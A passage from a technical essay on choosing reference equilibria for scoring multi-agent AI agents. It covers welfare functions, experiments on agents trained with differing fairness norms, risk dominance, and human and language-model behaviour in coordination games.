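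### Four welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues compare four common welfare functions. In the table, V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs, which they get if they fail to agree. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off.

| Welfare function | Outcome it selects |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The one with the largest sum, V₁ + V₂ |
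| Egalitarian | The Pareto-optimal one in which the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ is largest |
| Nash | The one with the largest product, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal one in which the players' gains over disagreement are closest to the ratio of the largest gains each could have had |

Nash welfare comes from John Nash's work on bargaining and has no direct connection with Nash equilibrium. An outcome can maximize Nash welfare without being an equilibrium.

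All four functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' labels doesn't change an outcome's welfare. In some games, this is enough to choose between equilibria. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, one with payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other with payoffs of 1 and 11. No impartial welfare function ranks the second higher, because it has a lower total, a more unequal split and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. But many games have two or more equilibria that an impartial evaluator could reasonably defend.

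### Bach or Stravinsky with unequal stakes

The smallest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky from Stastny and colleagues' experiments. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky, but the row player has more at stake.

| | Column plays Bach | Column plays Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

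Both-Bach and both-Stravinsky are equilibria. (In a third, the players randomise and get 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for both.) The utilitarian function selects both-Bach because its total payoff is 5 rather than 4, while the egalitarian function selects both-Stravinsky because the worse-off player gets 2 rather than 1.

If the disagreement payoffs are 0, the Nash product is 4 in both equilibria. The players can raise it by tossing a fair coin that both can see, then going to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They then average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, the highest available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function selects the same coin toss because these averages have the same two-to-one ratio as the most that each player could gain, 4 and 2.

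The coin toss is a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared or private signal and none gains by ignoring it. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the players can't randomise together without a signal. If an evaluator allows only Nash equilibria, the tie for highest welfare remains, and the column player's reference payoff could be 1 or 2. In repeated play, the players can alternate between the tied equilibria instead of tossing a coin.

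Now take a column agent that always yields by playing Bach. A best-responding row player also plays Bach, and the agent earns 1. A hostile row player plays Stravinsky, and both get 0.

| Welfare function | Reference | Column's reference payoff | Score, best-responding opponent | Score, hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Both-Bach | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
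| Egalitarian | Both-Stravinsky | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A column agent that always gives way to a self-interested opponent loses nothing relative to the utilitarian reference, which already assigns it the smaller share. A row agent that always yields by playing Stravinsky earns 2 against a best-responding opponent, which is 2 less than the utilitarian reference, 1 less than the coin toss and equal to the egalitarian reference. A utilitarian evaluator would therefore call only the yielding row agent exploited, while an egalitarian evaluator would call only the yielding column agent exploited.

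Agreeing on a welfare function doesn't always single out one equilibrium either. In the symmetric version of the game, the equilibria give the players 3 and 2, or 2 and 3, so the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions all rank them equally. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* warns developers that two teams training their agents to maximise the same function may still end up with incompatible agents. It also describes a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs, in which two ideas of fairness conflict. If the players take turns, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. To get equal averages, they would have to play the outcome that favours one of them twelve times for every seven times they play the other.

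### Dependence on payoff units

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 3 doesn't change that player's preferences or the game's equilibria, but it can change which equilibrium has the highest welfare. If we triple the column player's payoffs, both-Bach gives the players 4 and 3, and both-Stravinsky gives them 2 and 6. The totals are 7 and 8, so the utilitarian function selects both-Stravinsky. The yielding column agent gets 3, while its reference payoff is 6. In the original units, its score has risen from 0 to 1, although neither player behaves differently. Any multiplier above 2 causes this switch.

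The egalitarian choice also changes, but in the opposite direction. It is now both-Bach, where the worse-off player gets 3, compared with 2 in both-Stravinsky. (If the players can toss a weighted coin, the egalitarian choice is to play both-Bach 80% of the time, which gives each player 3.6.) The utilitarian ranking depends on units even in the example of 15 and 10 against 1 and 11. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by 15, the totals become 165 and 166, so the equilibrium that seemed unreasonable has the higher utilitarian welfare.

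The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions avoid this problem. Tripling one player's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, triples every Nash product, so their order stays the same. However, the evaluator still has to choose the disagreement payoffs. If the row player could earn 2 without an agreement, both-Bach would have the highest Nash product, and the column player's reference payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.

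Each of the four welfare functions has a drawback of this kind. Stastny and colleagues list three further properties that a welfare function might have, and none of the four functions has all three.

| | Unaffected by payoff units | Unaffected by irrelevant alternatives | No player loses when payoffs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
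| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |

A benchmark that fails the last property can fall even though none of the player's payoffs has fallen. Suppose the row player's payoff in both-Stravinsky rises from 2 to 3.5. The utilitarian function switches to that equilibrium because its total is now 5.5, and the row player's reference payoff falls from 4 to 3.5. A row agent that earned 3 before and after the change would therefore look less exploited afterward.

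Adding an option that nobody takes can change what the Kalai-Smorodinsky function selects. Suppose both players can also attend a third concert, which would pay the row player 0 and the column player 3, and that both still get 0 if they attend different concerts. The largest possible gains are now 4 and 3, so the function selects a mixture of the original two concerts that pays 2.4 and 1.8. The column player's reference payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.8, although the players never go to the third concert. The Nash function still selects 3 and 1.5.

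### Agents trained on different welfare functions

An agent that does well by one welfare function may do badly with a partner that follows a different one. Stastny and colleagues, who call this normative disagreement, trained agents in four environments to study it.

Two of the environments, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players of different colours move around a grid. Each player gets 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. The players do best overall if they leave each other's coins alone.

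The other two environments offer several ways to cooperate. One is a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. The other is a version of the Coin Game with a "cooperation" coin, which the players can collect only by stepping on it together, and a "disagreement" coin, which only the player of the same colour can collect. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. If the welfare function also gives weight to equality, the other player sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

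The experiments used two learning algorithms. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) extends tit-for-tat to games where copying the other player's last move may make no sense. It learns a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward, and it switches to punishment when it detects a departure from the cooperative policy. The second algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), accounts for how a player's updates will affect what its opponent learns. LOLA doesn't take a welfare function as input, but it may still settle on an outcome that scores well under a particular one.

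The researchers compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining environments, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play if they had maximised the same welfare function, and much worse if they had maximised different ones.

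*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports average payoffs for amTFT in repeated Bach or Stravinsky. Some agents maximised the sum of payoffs, and others used an inequity-averse function that subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards, with 40 training runs for each.

| Pairing | Row player | Column player |
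|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the two kinds of agent met, they never coordinated. The column player's loss in that pairing is 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the welfare function used to choose the reference, but the row player lost at least as much. The contrast might be less clean in practice than in the table, because utilitarian training sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome and, according to the published paper, the researchers discarded those runs.

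LOLA agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but only 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. Each run had settled near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which are the best of these outcomes under the utilitarian, Nash and inequity-averse welfare functions respectively. The cross-play averages are close to the players' security values in the one-round game, 1.33 and 0.67, so learning to cooperate had on average gained these agents almost nothing over what each could have guaranteed alone.

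To compare environments, the published paper scores each pair of agents by every welfare function used in the experiment and keeps the highest score. A score of 0 means disagreement, and 1 means the outcome is optimal by at least one of the functions. This avoids favouring the utilitarian or the inequity-averse outcome. However, the score measures how well the pair cooperated, so it doesn't show how much either agent lost.

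### Flexibility and exploitability

Stastny and colleagues then built what they call norm-adaptive agents by giving amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. Each agent starts with one function from its set and draws again if its partner seems to be following a different welfare function. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as defection. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, utilitarian agents scored 0.82 with separately trained utilitarian partners, 0.12 with inequity-averse partners and 0.69 with partners that accepted either function.

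But a flexible agent ends up following whatever an inflexible partner insists on. The earlier draft shows this with a simple protocol. Each agent announces the set of welfare functions it will accept. If the sets overlap, they follow a function drawn at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each follows its own default policy. The average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky were as follows.

| | Column accepts utilitarian | Column accepts inequity-averse | Column accepts either |
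|---|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents get 3 and 1.5, but they aren't in equilibrium. The row player would get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and the column player would get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. In a pure coordination game, where the players don't care which option they agree on, neither would gain by accepting only one option.

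Whether flexibility makes an agent more exploitable depends on the type of opponent. Against a best-responding row player, a flexible column agent earns 1 and an inflexible one, which accepts only the inequity-averse function, earns 2, so the flexible agent is more exploitable by 1, whatever the reference. A hostile row player who must use the protocol can also hold the flexible agent to 1, but it can hold the inflexible agent to 0 by refusing to compromise. Flexibility therefore lowers the agent's payoff against opponents that pursue their own interests but protects it against opponents that would rather see the negotiation fail. An evaluation could report both exploitability and welfare so that readers can judge the trade-off.

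### Checking the bound behind the trade-off

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues try to derive the trade-off from a general bound. They consider two equilibria, E and E′, that maximise different welfare functions. They state that if the row player follows its strategy from E and the column player follows its strategy from E′, each player earns at most the smaller of its payoffs in E and E′. They argue that otherwise one of the players could gain by switching strategies, so E or E′ would not be an equilibrium.

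The equilibrium conditions imply only a weaker result, that a player's cross-play payoff can't exceed its payoff in the equilibrium its partner is following. Because E′ is an equilibrium, the row player can't gain by switching from its E′ strategy to its E strategy while the column player stays with E′. That switch produces the cross-play outcome, so the row player earns at most its payoff in E′. By the same reasoning, the column player earns at most its payoff in E. A player's cross-play payoff can still exceed its payoff in the equilibrium it is following itself.

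A small game shows that the stronger claim is false.

| | Column follows E | Column follows E′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row follows E** | 1, 6 | 2, 0.5 |
| **Row follows E′** | 0, 0 | 5, 1.5 |

E pays the row player 1 and the column player 6. It is an equilibrium because switching alone would give the row player 0 or the column player 0.5. E′ pays them 5 and 1.5, and is an equilibrium because switching alone would give the row player 2 or the column player 0. The utilitarian function selects E, with a total of 7 against 6.5. With disagreement payoffs of 0, the Nash function selects E′, with a product of 7.5 against 6. If the row player follows E and the column player follows E′, they get 2 and 0.5, and both would prefer E′, as the appendix requires. But the row player's 2 is more than the 1 it gets in E, so the stated bound fails.

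In this outcome, each player follows the equilibrium that favours the other. The bound does hold when each player insists on the equilibrium it prefers, because each player's partner is then following the equilibrium that is worse for that player. In the counterexample, two players who insist get 0 each, below their caps of 1 and 1.5. The error therefore doesn't affect the case that matters most for bargaining.

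The trade-off also applies to partners who insist on what they prefer. If the row player's strategy is part of E, no column strategy can earn more against it than the column player gets in E. Suppose the row player normally expects both-Bach but gives way to a column player who insists on Stravinsky. The column player then gets 2 by insisting but only 1 by conforming, so the row player's policy is not part of the both-Bach equilibrium. Giving way does not create this incentive if the partner would do at least as well in the row player's equilibrium.

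The appendix also proves that, under certain conditions, refusing to give way can lead to permanent conflict. Two agents follow policies that are optimal under different welfare functions, and each punishes any deviation forever. Eventually each sees the other as a deviator, and from then on neither earns more than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. The proof cites the faulty bound, but the assumption that both players would prefer another outcome is enough without it. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player punishes by playing Bach and the column player by playing Stravinsky, so both get 0.

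### Finding the highest-welfare equilibrium

An evaluator can find every equilibrium of a two-by-two game by hand, but this soon becomes impractical in larger games. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that even approximating the highest total payoff in any Nash equilibrium is NP-hard.

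Conitzer and Sandholm's proof turns a logical formula into a game. The game always has one equilibrium with low payoffs, and it has better ones exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. A fast method for finding the best equilibrium would therefore also quickly decide whether such a formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

The hard part is finding which actions each player uses. Once we fix the set of actions that each player may choose with positive probability, the equilibrium conditions in a two-player game become linear, and a computer can solve them quickly. But with 20 actions per player, there are about a trillion pairs of sets to try. Some algorithms can skip many of these pairs, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of actions.

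The best correlated equilibrium is much easier to find if the game is small enough to write out as a matrix. The unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes, and each condition requires that a player who receives a recommendation can't gain by taking some other action. In Bach or Stravinsky, let a be the probability of both-Bach, d the probability of both-Stravinsky, b the probability that only the row player goes to Bach and c the probability that only the column player does. The conditions are

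4a ≥ 2b, 2d ≥ 4c, a ≥ 2c and 2d ≥ b

The first condition is that a row player told to play Bach doesn't gain by playing Stravinsky, and the others cover the remaining recommendations. These conditions and the total payoff, 5a + 4d, are linear in the probabilities, so maximising the payoff is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With 20 actions per player, there are 400 probabilities and 760 conditions. Maximising the egalitarian function also leads to a linear program. But for games with many players or many moves, the matrix can be too large to write out.

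Using correlated equilibria can raise the benchmark. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Say they get 6 each if both swerve, 0 each if they crash, and 7 for going straight and 2 for swerving if they do different things. The Nash equilibrium with the highest total has both drivers randomising, which gives them an average of 4.67 each. A mediator can raise this to 5.25 if half the time it tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one driver, chosen at random, to swerve and the other to go straight. This higher benchmark raises every agent's score by about 0.58. Whether it is fair depends on whether the agents have a mediator, since they can't reach it without one.

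### Grading language models by welfare

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades language models by whether their choices lead to the outcome with the highest welfare. It contains 1,535 scenarios generated from a catalogue of AI risks, each based on one of six two-by-two games. In one scenario, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit or accelerate work on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The model chooses for each side separately, and its two choices count as correct if together they maximise the sum of the payoffs.

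Across 15 models, 61% of the pairs were correct. The rate was 47% in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky, 77% in Chicken and 80% in pure coordination games. It was 57% in Stag Hunt, which has the same structure as the running game. Another 19% of the Stag Hunt pairs ended in the equivalent of both-Safe. The grading treats this outcome as no better than a mismatch, although in the running game a mismatch leaves both firms worse off than both-Safe does.

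The benchmark's target isn't always an equilibrium. In its Prisoner's Dilemmas, the target is mutual cooperation, which isn't an equilibrium of a single round. If we used mutual cooperation as the reference for an exploitability score, every policy would lose at least 2 against a hostile opponent under the payoffs used earlier. Cobben and colleagues also report how often models reach an equilibrium, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, models that reach the equilibrium miss the benchmark's target.

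The grading also doesn't show which player lost. When different models play each other, accuracy is about 6 points lower on average than when each plays itself. The drop is largest for the most cooperative models. Claude 4.5 Opus falls from 88% to 67%, mainly because its partners defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a pairing counts as incorrect for both models, although the defector gets its best payoff and the cooperator its worst, a difference that an exploitability score would capture.

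The models' choices depended heavily on presentation. When given the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios without the stories, models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. In a separate test on six models, Cobben and colleagues added a trusted mediator who privately recommended each player's part in the outcome with the highest Nash welfare, which raised accuracy by 31 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the mediator's advice isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to cooperate still gains by defecting.

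Because another language model generated the payoffs, Cobben and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the exact numbers. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare functions select the same outcomes in 90% of scenarios and disagree only in Chicken. The researchers also replaced each scenario's payoffs 1,000 times with other numbers ranked in the same order. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they kept only replacements in which mutual cooperation still had the highest total. The best outcome changed only in Chicken, in 67% of the draws. Accuracy fell by 8 points on average, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

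These replacements changed both players' payoffs in the same way, so they don't show what happens when only one player's units change. Cobben and colleagues justify a common scale by the symmetry of the games. Without a common scale, the utilitarian answer depends on the choice of units, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, tripling the second player's payoffs gives mutual cooperation a total of 3 + 9 = 12. If only the second player defects, the total is 0 + 15 = 15, so the utilitarian function would recommend that the first player cooperate and the second defect.

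## What if the reference is the risk-dominant equilibrium?

Aiming for the equilibrium with the highest welfare can be risky. In the running game, a firm that plays Joint while the other plays Safe gets −2. An evaluator might instead choose the equilibrium that cautious players would probably reach. The usual candidate is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection.

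### Comparing losses from deviating

The simplest definition of risk dominance applies to two-by-two games with two equilibria in which each player would lose by switching alone. We call the amount a player would lose their deviation loss. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses.

In the running game, a firm that leaves both-Joint drops from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, so the product of the two firms' losses is 9. A firm that leaves both-Safe drops from 3 to −2, a loss of 5, so the product is 25. Both-Safe has the larger product and is therefore the reference. The agent's benchmark is 3, compared with 4 under the highest-welfare reference.

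The product rule is equivalent to comparing how sure the players need to be. At both-Safe, a firm should switch to Joint only if it thinks the other will play Joint with probability above 5/8. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, adds the two players' thresholds. If the sum is above 1, the equilibrium they would be leaving is risk-dominant. Here the sum is 5/4, so both-Safe is risk-dominant.

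Harsanyi and Selten prove that only this rule meets four conditions. The rule must always give exactly one result, which may be a tie. The result must be a tie when the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. It must depend only on the players' best responses. And if an equilibrium is ahead or tied, making it more attractive to one player must put it ahead.

The choice of equilibrium depends only on best responses, so changing the payoff units doesn't affect it. The same is true of the Nash welfare function. But the score can change even when best responses don't. The earlier bonus of 6 whenever the other firm plays Safe leaves both-Safe risk-dominant but raises the agent's payoff there to 9. If an agent always plays Safe, its score against a hostile opponent would rise from 2 to 8.

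The rule can also produce a tie. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the deviation losses are 4 and 1 at both-Bach and 2 and 2 at both-Stravinsky, so both products are 4. Doubling the column player's payoffs makes the game symmetric, and Harsanyi and Selten require a symmetric game to have a symmetric solution. Their theory therefore selects the mixed equilibrium, which gives the column player 2/3 in the original units. A column agent that always yields gets 1 against a best-responding opponent, so it scores −1/3, which is lower than its score under any of the four welfare functions.

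### Why players might end up there

One argument for the risk-dominant equilibrium is that a player with no idea what the other will do might treat both actions as equally likely. In the running game, Joint then yields an average of 1 and Safe yields 2. In any symmetric two-by-two game of this kind, the best reply to even odds is the risk-dominant action. But a player who has met the other before, or knows how others usually play, has no reason to assume even odds.

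Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derive the odds from small errors in what players know about the payoffs. Games with such errors are called global games. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, explain the argument for a game much like the running game. To apply it here, suppose that Safe pays each firm an extra amount t, and that each firm sees only a slightly inaccurate estimate of t. If q is the probability that the other firm plays Joint, Joint's advantage over Safe is

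8q − 5 − t

Whatever the other firm does, Safe is better if t is above 3, and Joint is better if t is below −5. If all values of t over a wide range were equally likely beforehand, each firm thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it.

If a firm's estimate is exactly 3, there is a 1/2 chance that the other firm's estimate is higher, in which case the other firm plays Safe. So q is at most 1/2, Joint's advantage is at most 4 − 5 − 3 = −4, and the firm plays Safe. The same reasoning then applies to estimates slightly below 3, and continues down to t = −1, where 8 × 1/2 − 5 − t is zero. Similar steps upwards from −5 show that firms play Joint for estimates up to −1. In the running game t is 0, so both firms play Safe, however small the errors are.

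This result depends on the firms' estimates being correlated, which they are because both are estimates of the same t. Van Damme and Carlsson also discuss independent disturbances, which have a different effect. Suppose each firm has a small, independent chance of having a private reason to play Safe. If that chance is no more than 3/8, a firm without such a reason still does best to play Joint, provided it expects the other to play Joint whenever it has no such reason either. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of uncertainty depends on the context. An evaluator who relies on the argument therefore needs a reason to think the agents are uncertain about a common factor.

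A third argument comes from 1993 evolutionary models by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and by Peyton Young. In these models, members of a population usually choose the best response to what others have been doing but occasionally make mistakes. If 80 firms are all playing Safe, roughly 50 must switch by mistake before Joint becomes the best response. If all are playing Joint, roughly 30 mistakes are enough to make Safe the best response. When mistakes are rare, 30 at once are far more likely than 50, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time at both-Safe. Economists call such an outcome stochastically stable.

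The wait may be too long to matter, though. If each firm independently errs 1% of the time, the chance that 30 particular firms all err in the same round is 10⁻⁶⁰. A large population that starts at both-Joint will probably still be there when the evaluation ends.

### Payoff dominance and promises

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory puts payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance when the two conflict, on the assumption that rational players can count on each other to see their common interest. The theory therefore selects both-Joint in the running game.

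Van Damme finds their arguments for this priority not fully convincing, and he and Carlsson illustrate the difficulty with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the better equilibrium, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept too. They suspect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

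Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talking may not help. Van Damme presents a version of Aumann's example in which two players get 4 each if both take a risky action and 2 each if both take a safe one. If they choose differently, the risky player gets 0 and the safe player gets 3. Suppose one player promises to take the risky action. Whether or not they intend to keep the promise, they want the other player to take the risky action, since even a player who breaks the promise then gets 3 instead of 2. They would make the promise either way, so it gives the other player no reason to trust them.

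The objection doesn't apply to the running game. A firm that plans to play Safe gets 3 if the other plays Safe and only 1 if the other plays Joint, so it has no reason to promise Joint falsely. If we raise that 1 to 3.5, both-Joint is still an equilibrium, but a firm that plans to play Safe now gains by persuading the other to play Joint. An evaluator should check which kind of game the agents are playing before choosing between the two references for agents that can communicate. Both-Safe is risk-dominant in both games, so risk dominance alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

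### Sudden changes in the benchmark

A tiny change in a game can switch the risk-dominant equilibrium and so change the benchmark abruptly. In the running game, suppose the payoff to a firm that plays Joint alone rises gradually from −2. The deviation loss at both-Safe then falls, until it equals the deviation loss at both-Joint when the payoff reaches 0. The benchmark is 3 when the payoff is −0.01 and 4 when it is 0.01.

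The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem, and there the change can come from how long the players expect to interact. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player. The discount factor δ is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can also stand for the probability of another round.

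We compare grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, with always-defect. When the two meet, grim trigger gets 0 in the first round and always-defect gets 5, and both get 1 in every later round. We multiply each discounted total by 1 − δ to express payoffs per round.

| Agent's payoff per round | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
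| **Agent plays grim trigger** | 3 | δ |
| **Agent always defects** | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium if neither gains by defecting, which requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium for any δ below 1. The deviation loss is 4δ − 2 at the first equilibrium and 1 − δ at the second. Grim trigger is risk-dominant when 4δ − 2 > 1 − δ, which means δ > 0.6, and the two equilibria tie at δ = 0.6.

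When the discount factor δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but the reference payoff is 1 per round. Just above 0.6, the reference payoff is 3. An agent that always defects earns 1 per round against a best-responding opponent in either case, so its score jumps from 0 at δ = 0.59 to 2 at δ = 0.61. Grim trigger earns 3 against such an opponent, so its score jumps from −2 to 0. A developer who tests an agent at several discount factors could mistake this jump for a change in the agent's behaviour. Plotting the reference payoff next to the score would prevent that.

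The thresholds also depend on which strategies the evaluator compares. Tit-for-tat gives the same table when paired with always defect, so it too appears risk-dominant above 0.6. But two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium in the full game only when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.61, a player can exploit tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5/1.61, or about 3.11 per round.

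Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed applying risk dominance to the repeated game in this way. In *Stag Hunt at the Prison*, Jagau (2019) calls their criterion the most popular refinement to come out of experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What people choose

If risk dominance is used as a prediction, it should match how people play. Experimenters usually test it on the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Hunting stag corresponds to Joint and hunting hare to Safe.

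Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments. They measured how risky stag was by its basin of attraction, the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best response. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is above 0.5. In the running game, Joint's basin is 0.375. People chose stag more often when its basin was larger, but among treatments with basins between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

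Most of those treatments had similar basins, so the researchers ran a new experiment with a wider range of basins. In each of 15 rounds, participants played 16 stag hunts at once with a new partner. Each player earned 90 if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare, and the payoffs for choosing differently varied between games. The table shows four of the games.

| Payoff to lone stag, lone hare | Basin of stag | Risk-dominant action | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
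|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 65 | 0.385 | Hare | 47% | 20% |
| 40, 85 | 0.2 | Hare | 60% | 50% |
| 20, 45 | 0.529 | Stag | 59% | 40% |
| 40, 25 | 0.765 | Stag | 84% | 97% |

The game in the first row has almost the same basin as the running game, and play moved towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. By our count, most people chose the risk-dominant action in the last round in 14 of the 16 games. They split evenly in one game, and most chose the other action in the remaining one. That is a good record for such a simple rule, but groups playing the same game could differ widely. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, with a basin of 0.565, over 90% of one group came to choose stag, while in another group the share fell below 20%.

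People's choices also depend on how the game is presented. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave other participants only the game in the first row, far more chose stag, and the share could rise with experience even though hare was risk-dominant. The researchers suspected that this was because playing 16 games at once was more demanding, but complicating the single game by offering five actions instead of two didn't bring the share back down. Paying people in lottery tickets, a method meant to make them neutral towards risk, also made little difference.

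Risk dominance also does not measure how much better one equilibrium is than the other. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compares two games in which hare is risk-dominant by the same margin. Between the first round and round 75, the share of people choosing stag fell from 64% to 50% in the first game and rose from 81% to 88% in the second. Silva attributes the difference to a larger gap between the two equilibrium payoffs in the second game.

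Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, separated the effects of payoff dominance and risk dominance by independently varying the choices' strategic incentives and welfare effects. Participants made one-shot choices from lists, got no feedback and reported what they expected others to do. Both payoff dominance and risk dominance affected their choices. Differences in what they expected of others explained their reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance. An evaluator who wants to predict play may therefore learn more by asking about expectations than by computing deviation losses.

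Two other results show that neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance always predicts what people play. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half the participants chose the corresponding action. In Rigos (2022), a minor change to the visual display of an investment game prompted people to use a different kind of strategy, which moved average play from the risk-dominant equilibrium towards the payoff-dominant one.

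### What learning algorithms and language models choose

Learning algorithms can settle on the worse equilibrium for the same reason people do. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt for 2,000 rounds. Selfish agents often ended up foraging separately. Pairs reached the better equilibrium more often when one or both agents also valued their partner's reward.

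Their formula shows how such training would change the running game. If each firm gives weight α to the other's payoff and 1 − α to its own, it should play Joint when the other does so with probability above (5 − 3α)/8. This threshold is 5/8 for selfish firms and 7/16 for firms that weigh both payoffs equally, and both-Joint becomes risk-dominant once α exceeds 1/3. An evaluator must therefore decide whether to compute the reference from the agents' training objectives, which would give a benchmark of 4 in this example, or from what the outcomes are worth to the people the agents represent, which would give 3.

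*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI investor in a model of a mutual fund. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors decide whether to redeem their shares or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems, where θ measures the strength of the economy, but less if others redeem, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. Between these values, everyone redeeming and everyone staying are both equilibria.

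One kind of investor used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Over 25 training runs of 500,000 episodes each, these investors consistently switched from all redeeming to all staying at about θ = 0.558. Staying becomes the best reply at that point if every other investor tosses a fair coin to choose between staying and redeeming. Anand and colleagues identify this threshold with risk dominance.

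The other kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, with a separate copy for each investor. All the copies received the same instructions, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed. Their written reasoning at θ = 0.55 shows that copies stayed if they expected the others to find the efficient outcome, and redeemed if they expected the others to be cautious, assumed even odds or planned for the worst case.

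When the investors instead received noisy private estimates of θ, the language models' choices clustered around the cutoff that the theory of global games predicts. This is good evidence for the argument from noise, but only in noisy settings, because with exact information the same model didn't behave as if there were a little noise.

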